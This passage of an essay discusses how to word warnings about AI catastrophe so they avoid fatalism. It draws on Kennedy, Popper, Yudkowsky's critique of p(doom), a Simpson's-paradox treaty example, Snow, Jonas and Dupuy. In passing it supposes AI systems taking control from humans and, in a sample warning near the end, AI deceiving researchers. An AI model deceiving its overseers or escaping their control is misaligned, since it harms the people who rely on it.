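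People who use Kennedy's case to defend gloomy forecasts about AI also have to consider how he worded his warning. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks a warning may work best if it presents the disaster as certain, but Kennedy's warning included an "unless". He was answering a question about the test-ban talks, so his audience could tell what the "unless" referred to. He was also one of the few people who could help prevent what he forecast. The talks had been stuck for months over how many inspections each side would allow, and that summer he settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind hardest to detect from abroad.

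## How can a warning be worded so that it does not counsel resignation?

Kennedy used the word "unless" to tell his listeners what could be done about the danger as well as how large it was. The philosopher Karl Popper stressed the difference between those two kinds of statement in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. In his example, a forecaster might say that a typhoon is coming, which Popper called a prophecy because it concerns an event that nobody can prevent. Or she might say that a shelter will withstand the typhoon only if it has concrete buttresses on its north side. Popper called this a technological prediction, because engineers work from statements of that kind.

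Popper accepted storm warnings, which give people time to take shelter, but he rejected historicism, the belief that social science should foretell the course of history. Marx was his chief example. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* expresses this contrast as "if you want A, do B" versus "A will happen".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a scientific law is a concealed conditional, so "All As are X" means that if anything is an A, it is X. Popper held that such a law yields a prediction only when combined with a statement of the initial conditions. In the trap argument, the payoff table is the law, and the statement of initial conditions is the claim that real developers have those payoffs and will keep them. Popper complained that historicists forget how much a trend depends on its conditions, and so cannot imagine "a change in the conditions of change".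 People who conclude from the trap argument that nothing can stop the race make the same mistake.

In the preface quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper allows forecasts that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". He rules out forecasting history so far as it depends on new knowledge, since nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. A strict follower of Popper would presumably refuse to give any p(doom), because the danger depends on what AI researchers find out. That seems too strict to me, since probabilities can express ignorance as well as knowledge, but Popper's argument is a good reason to expect any p(doom) to change as researchers learn more.

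Even a true conditional may be of no use. Popper's student David Miller (2007), in *Putting Science to Work*, told an audience of engineers that scientific laws let us infer effects from causes, while an engineer starts from the effect she wants and needs a cause that she can bring about. If she finds a law whose cause is out of her reach, she still has to work out how to produce that cause. "If the great powers trusted each other, they would stop racing" may well be true, but a reader still won't know how to make them trust each other. Miller illustrates the gap between explaining something and knowing how to use it with Lord Rutherford, who helped to explain radioactivity in 1902 but in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Someone who understands a danger well can likewise be a poor judge of what people could do about it.

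### Putting the condition in

A familiar kind of warning might read, "The companies will race to superintelligence and it will probably kill us, because none of them can afford to stop." An author could add a condition to it in several ways.

| Form | The sentence rewritten |
|---|---|
| **Action-conditional probabilities** | "If the companies go on racing, I put the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent. If America and China limit training and inspect each other's data centres, I put it at 10." |
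| **A pair of scenarios** | "In one future, no company can see what the others are doing, so all of them hurry and one loses control of its system. In the other, inspectors report every large training run, and the companies can afford to wait." |
| **A policy that would suffice** | "The companies can't afford to stop alone. A treaty that limited training and let each side inspect the other would be enough to prevent a catastrophe." |

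*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints a thread in which Yudkowsky objected to the use of p(doom). He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading dates for AGI at parties, and now they were trading values of p(doom), which he thought served as "some sort of weird astrological sign". His first objection was that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular action. He added that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that most have no training in giving probabilities, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the intuition.

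Isaac King (2024) complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the number can refer to many different things. A reader of his essay imagined Alice, whose p(doom) is 90 per cent, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5 per cent. Both think AI will very probably take control of the future away from humans, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't, so she takes him for an optimist. A commenter on another copy of the essay thought the number creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as if doom were a constant of physics, because it isn't conditioned on anything people do.

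A conditional warning can still counsel resignation. "If we get AGI, we will probably die soon afterwards" sounds like fate to anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable. The post that reprints Yudkowsky's thread recommends separating the overall risk from the risk if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques. Someone replied that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the second estimate could greatly overstate the danger, and people would still quote it as a forecast of what will happen. A useful condition describes a choice that somebody could make in a situation that could actually arise.

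Yudkowsky proposed replacing p(doom) with a question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" It is hard to answer without naming a policy, and anyone who answers "no policy would" has admitted to fatalism. One person's answer depended on how hard AGI is to build. If it takes far more computing power than today's best models use, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce by treaty. If somebody could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, there may be no policy that works. A single p(doom) would have averaged those two cases, and the reader wouldn't have learned that the answer depends on the cost of a training run.

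Other readers thought the question was nearly as bad as the number. They asked whether he meant the policy of the United Nations, of American regulators, or of twenty people at the top twenty laboratories. Several measures might work together when none would be enough alone, though someone pointed out that a package of policies is also a policy. The word "necessary" is a mistake, because if either of two treaties would be enough, neither is necessary. Readers also asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50 per cent, 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

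A defender of the question said this last complaint was like answering "replace the hinge" with a lecture on the probability that a new hinge will fix the door. Another reader replied that doors are much easier than history, and imagined asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years. In 1920, a confident person might have named the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men. Germany had long stopped complying by the time it invaded twenty years later. People who say a policy would be "enough" usually mean it would be enough if everybody kept to it.

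Scenarios deal with this better, because an author who narrates the treaty has to decide who enforces it. *AI 2040*, which is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction", is a scenario of this sort. But adding detail makes a story more convincing and less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, yet its average estimate was about three times as high. Readers may likewise think a treaty is more probable when they are told a detailed story of how it comes about. Also, if a scenario ends well after both inspections and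 a lucky breakthrough in safety research, nobody can tell how much the inspections contributed.

### In defence of the plain number

Some people who work on AI risk think it is worth giving an overall probability of AI takeover. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread, one of them called "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving a bottom line. But the same person said the most useful numbers in practice were conditional on how misaligned the AIs turn out to be and on what people do about it.

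In *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum writer argues instead that the number is useful for starting conversations. An AI company employee who puts the danger below 1 per cent probably hasn't heard the arguments, while one who puts it at 80 per cent has, and would do better to discuss what someone in that job should do. The writer's own figure is around 80 per cent, and most of the remaining 20 comes from the possibility that the American government stops everyone in the world from building superintelligence until it is safe.

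That second clause changes the meaning of the figure a good deal. Suppose that 18 of the 20 points come from the government stepping in, and that this always works. The government then has an 18 per cent chance of acting, and the risk if it doesn't is about 98 per cent. Someone who heard only "80 per cent" would not guess that the writer thinks one government could remove nearly all of the danger. So it can be reasonable to begin with the plain number, as long as one goes on to discuss the other 20 per cent.

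### A useful treaty that looks harmful

Conditional probabilities can mislead people too, even when they are accurate. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be grave or mild. Without a treaty, catastrophe follows in 80 per cent of the grave worlds and 10 per cent of the mild ones. A treaty halves these risks, to 40 and 5 per cent. But a grave danger frightens governments more, so they sign in 60 per cent of the grave worlds and only 10 per cent of the mild ones. Here is what happens in 2,000 such worlds, half of each kind.

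| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger, treaty | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Mild danger, treaty | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| **All worlds with a treaty** | **700** | **245** | **35%** |
| Grave danger, no treaty | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Mild danger, no treaty | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| **All worlds without a treaty** | **1,300** | **410** | **31.5%** |

A forecaster could truthfully report that the chance of catastrophe is 35 per cent with a treaty and 31.5 per cent without one. A senator who read this might well vote against the treaty, even though it halves the danger wherever governments sign it. The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it when the danger is already grave. Six in seven of the scenarios with a treaty are grave, compared with four in thirteen of those without one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

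The senator needs to know what signing would change. If governments signed in all 2,000 worlds, 450 (22.5 per cent) would end in catastrophe, compared with 900 (45 per cent) if they signed in none. Signing therefore lowers the risk by 22.5 percentage points. The error can also go the other way, for example if governments signed only in worlds where AI systems gave plenty of early warning.

This affects the sum for the headline probability, L × s + (1 − L) × r. With L at 35 per cent, the sum gives the correct total of 32.75 per cent only if s and r are the misleading figures of 35 and 31.5. To estimate how much a campaign for the treaty would reduce the risk, one has to use 22.5 and 45 instead. One also has to ask in which kind of world the campaign would succeed, since an extra treaty removes 40 points of risk in a grave world and only 5 in a mild one. On the day governments sign, a careful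 forecaster who knew nothing else would raise her headline probability from 32.75 to 35, because the signing is evidence of grave danger, and a newspaper could easily report this rise as the treaty having made things worse.

English can mark the difference by the form of the verb, as the philosopher Ernest Adams illustrated with another Kennedy example. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certainly true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second gunman was waiting. An author who means that a treaty reduces the danger should therefore write that it *would* halve the risk, and preferably add "whether the danger turns out to be grave or mild".

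### C. P. Snow's either-or

In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that the world faced an "either-or". Either the nuclear powers would accept limits on their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them, or the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. Snow admitted that an agreement carried risks. But he predicted that without one, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and that within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty and said that "between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate".

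This was in many ways a good warning. Snow named a lever, gave dates, and told the scientists in his audience that they had a duty to explain the choice to everyone else. But he didn't say how likely an agreement was. Writers on AI often leave this out too, and it can matter a great deal. Anna's total would drop from 66 to 38 per cent if she gave the levers a 60 per cent chance instead of 20.

Snow's certainty is harder to defend. He reasoned that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. That is true over a long enough period, but he allowed only ten years. A 5 per cent chance of an explosion each year gives a chance of about 40 per cent over ten years. For a 99 per cent chance within the decade, the yearly chance would have to be about 37 per cent.

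No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident in those ten years, but Snow's wording lets readers argue either way about whether he was wrong. His admirers can say that the condition failed, because the nuclear powers signed an agreement on tests in 1963. His critics can reply that the agreement left out underground tests, that both superpowers went on testing and building, and that China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Most of what Snow had put on the "or" side happened without the disaster. Even "going off" is imprecise, since the conventional explosives in some American bombs detonated in aircraft accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

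He could have said: "If the superpowers have not stopped all nuclear tests, including underground ones, by the end of 1963, there is a 40 per cent chance of a wartime or accidental nuclear explosion by the end of 1970." The condition would have been met, and the forecast would have counted mildly against him.

Snow spoke too boldly for anyone to accuse him of hedging, but a more timid forecaster can use the same form to avoid ever being wrong. "Unless we act wisely, AI will destroy us" can't be proved wrong, because the forecaster can say we were unwise if AI destroys us and wise if it doesn't.

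Careful drafting can't solve the whole problem, because we will see what happens with a treaty or without one, but not both. If the AI race continues without a treaty and we survive, that would favour an estimate of 10 per cent risk over one of 80 per cent by odds of 4.5 to 1, but it wouldn't show what a treaty would have done. An author can partly make up for this by adding smaller predictions that people can test soon. For example, governments could hide large training runs in a few of their own data centres and see how many the inspectors find. An author who expects inspections to work could predict that the inspectors will find nine out of ten.

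### Why not call it certain?

Two philosophers would object that these conditions and percentages weaken a warning. One of them, Hans Jonas, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when humanity's survival is at stake, we should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, and should treat a doubtful but possible disaster as certain. He also thought we should make ourselves afraid, because we find out what we value by imagining its loss. He considered it unjust to mock people who raised an alarm if the disaster never came, since having been wrong may be to their credit.

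Jonas was mainly proposing a rule for decisions. Dupuy turned it into a view about warnings in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying"). He thinks people have plenty of information about the disasters ahead of them but don't believe what they know. Someone who hears that there is a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe can take comfort in the other 30. So Dupuy wants us to regard the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and to work backwards from it.

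In a parable by Günther Anders, Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, so he puts on sackcloth and mourns in the street. People ask who has died, and he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may turn out to be false.

Dupuy has a point about belief, since executives who put the danger at 10 per cent or more and carry on building do seem to know something without quite believing it. But if Noah's neighbours had believed that the flood had already killed them, they would have had no reason to help. The carpenter came because he heard a threat with a way out. Jonah, another of Dupuy's prophets, told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days and mentioned no way out, but their king thought there might be one. He ordered a fast, asking "Who can tell if God will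 turn and repent", and God spared the city. Dupuy knows that a successful prophecy of this kind makes itself false. He answers, roughly, that the catastrophe always keeps some small weight in the future because an accident could bring it about, but then he is no longer calling it certain.

In a stag hunt, it also matters what a warning presents as certain, because fear of the danger encourages developers to pause and fear of a rival encourages them to race. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses certainty only about the consequence of building, which is safer than expressing certainty that a rival will build. But an author who puts the chance of that consequence at 70 per cent would be lying if she wrote that way, and readers who found out would trust her next warning less.

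Jonas's rule also leads to conflicting conclusions when there is more than one disaster to fear. Aschenbrenner could use it to argue that America must treat a permanent Chinese dictatorship as the certain result of slowing down, and his opponents could use it to argue the same about extinction if America doesn't slow down.

An old experiment on vaccination suggests that a frightening warning may need practical instructions rather than certainty. In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and two colleagues reported giving Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening leaflets made students more likely to say they wanted the vaccine. But only about 3 per cent of those who read a leaflet without practical instructions went to get it. When the leaflet came with a map to the health centre and a suggestion to plan a time, about 28 per cent went. Instructions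 without any frightening material seem to have had no effect. The result may not carry over to warnings about AI, because a student could deal with the risk of tetanus alone in an hour, and no one can do that with the risks of AI. Still, it gives authors a reason to say what can be done and who could do it.

### The parts of a warning

A warning that avoids fatalism needs a condition, the chance that the condition comes about, the effect of the lever, the people who could pull it, and the evidence that would change the author's mind. With the figures from the treaty example, it might read like this:

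> If nothing changes, the AI race has about a 45 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe by 2040. A treaty between America and China, signed by the end of 2029, that limited training and let each side inspect the other would roughly halve that risk. I think there is a 35 per cent chance of such a treaty. The two presidents would have to sign it, but Congress could start paying for inspection equipment next year. I would expect the treaty to reduce the risk by less if inspectors kept missing training runs that we had hidden to test them. I would worry less about the race if researchers learned to detect when an AI was deceiving them.

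It makes more sense for a warning to state what a group that can act together could achieve, such as a committee of Congress or the engineers at one company, and to be frank that each member supplies only a share of the effect. "Humanity can choose to stop" is true in a sense, but no single body makes decisions for humanity. If the warning instead told each reader what their own letter to Congress would achieve, the honest figure would be a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which few people would find encouraging. Because the effect depends on the group, the same author might need different warnings for different readers.

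A warning should say what evidence would change the author's estimate, including both evidence that would make the author more hopeful and evidence that would make the author less hopeful. Some of it should be evidence that could plausibly turn up in the next year or two. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the author is in Clare's position.

All this takes more than a hundred words, and p(doom) caught on partly because, as one reader of Yudkowsky's thread said, it fits into a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party. An author with room for one sentence might write, "A treaty with inspections would roughly halve the danger from AI, and Congress could start paying for the inspectors next year." This leaves out the evidence and the chance of getting the treaty, so the author should have both ready for anyone who asks.
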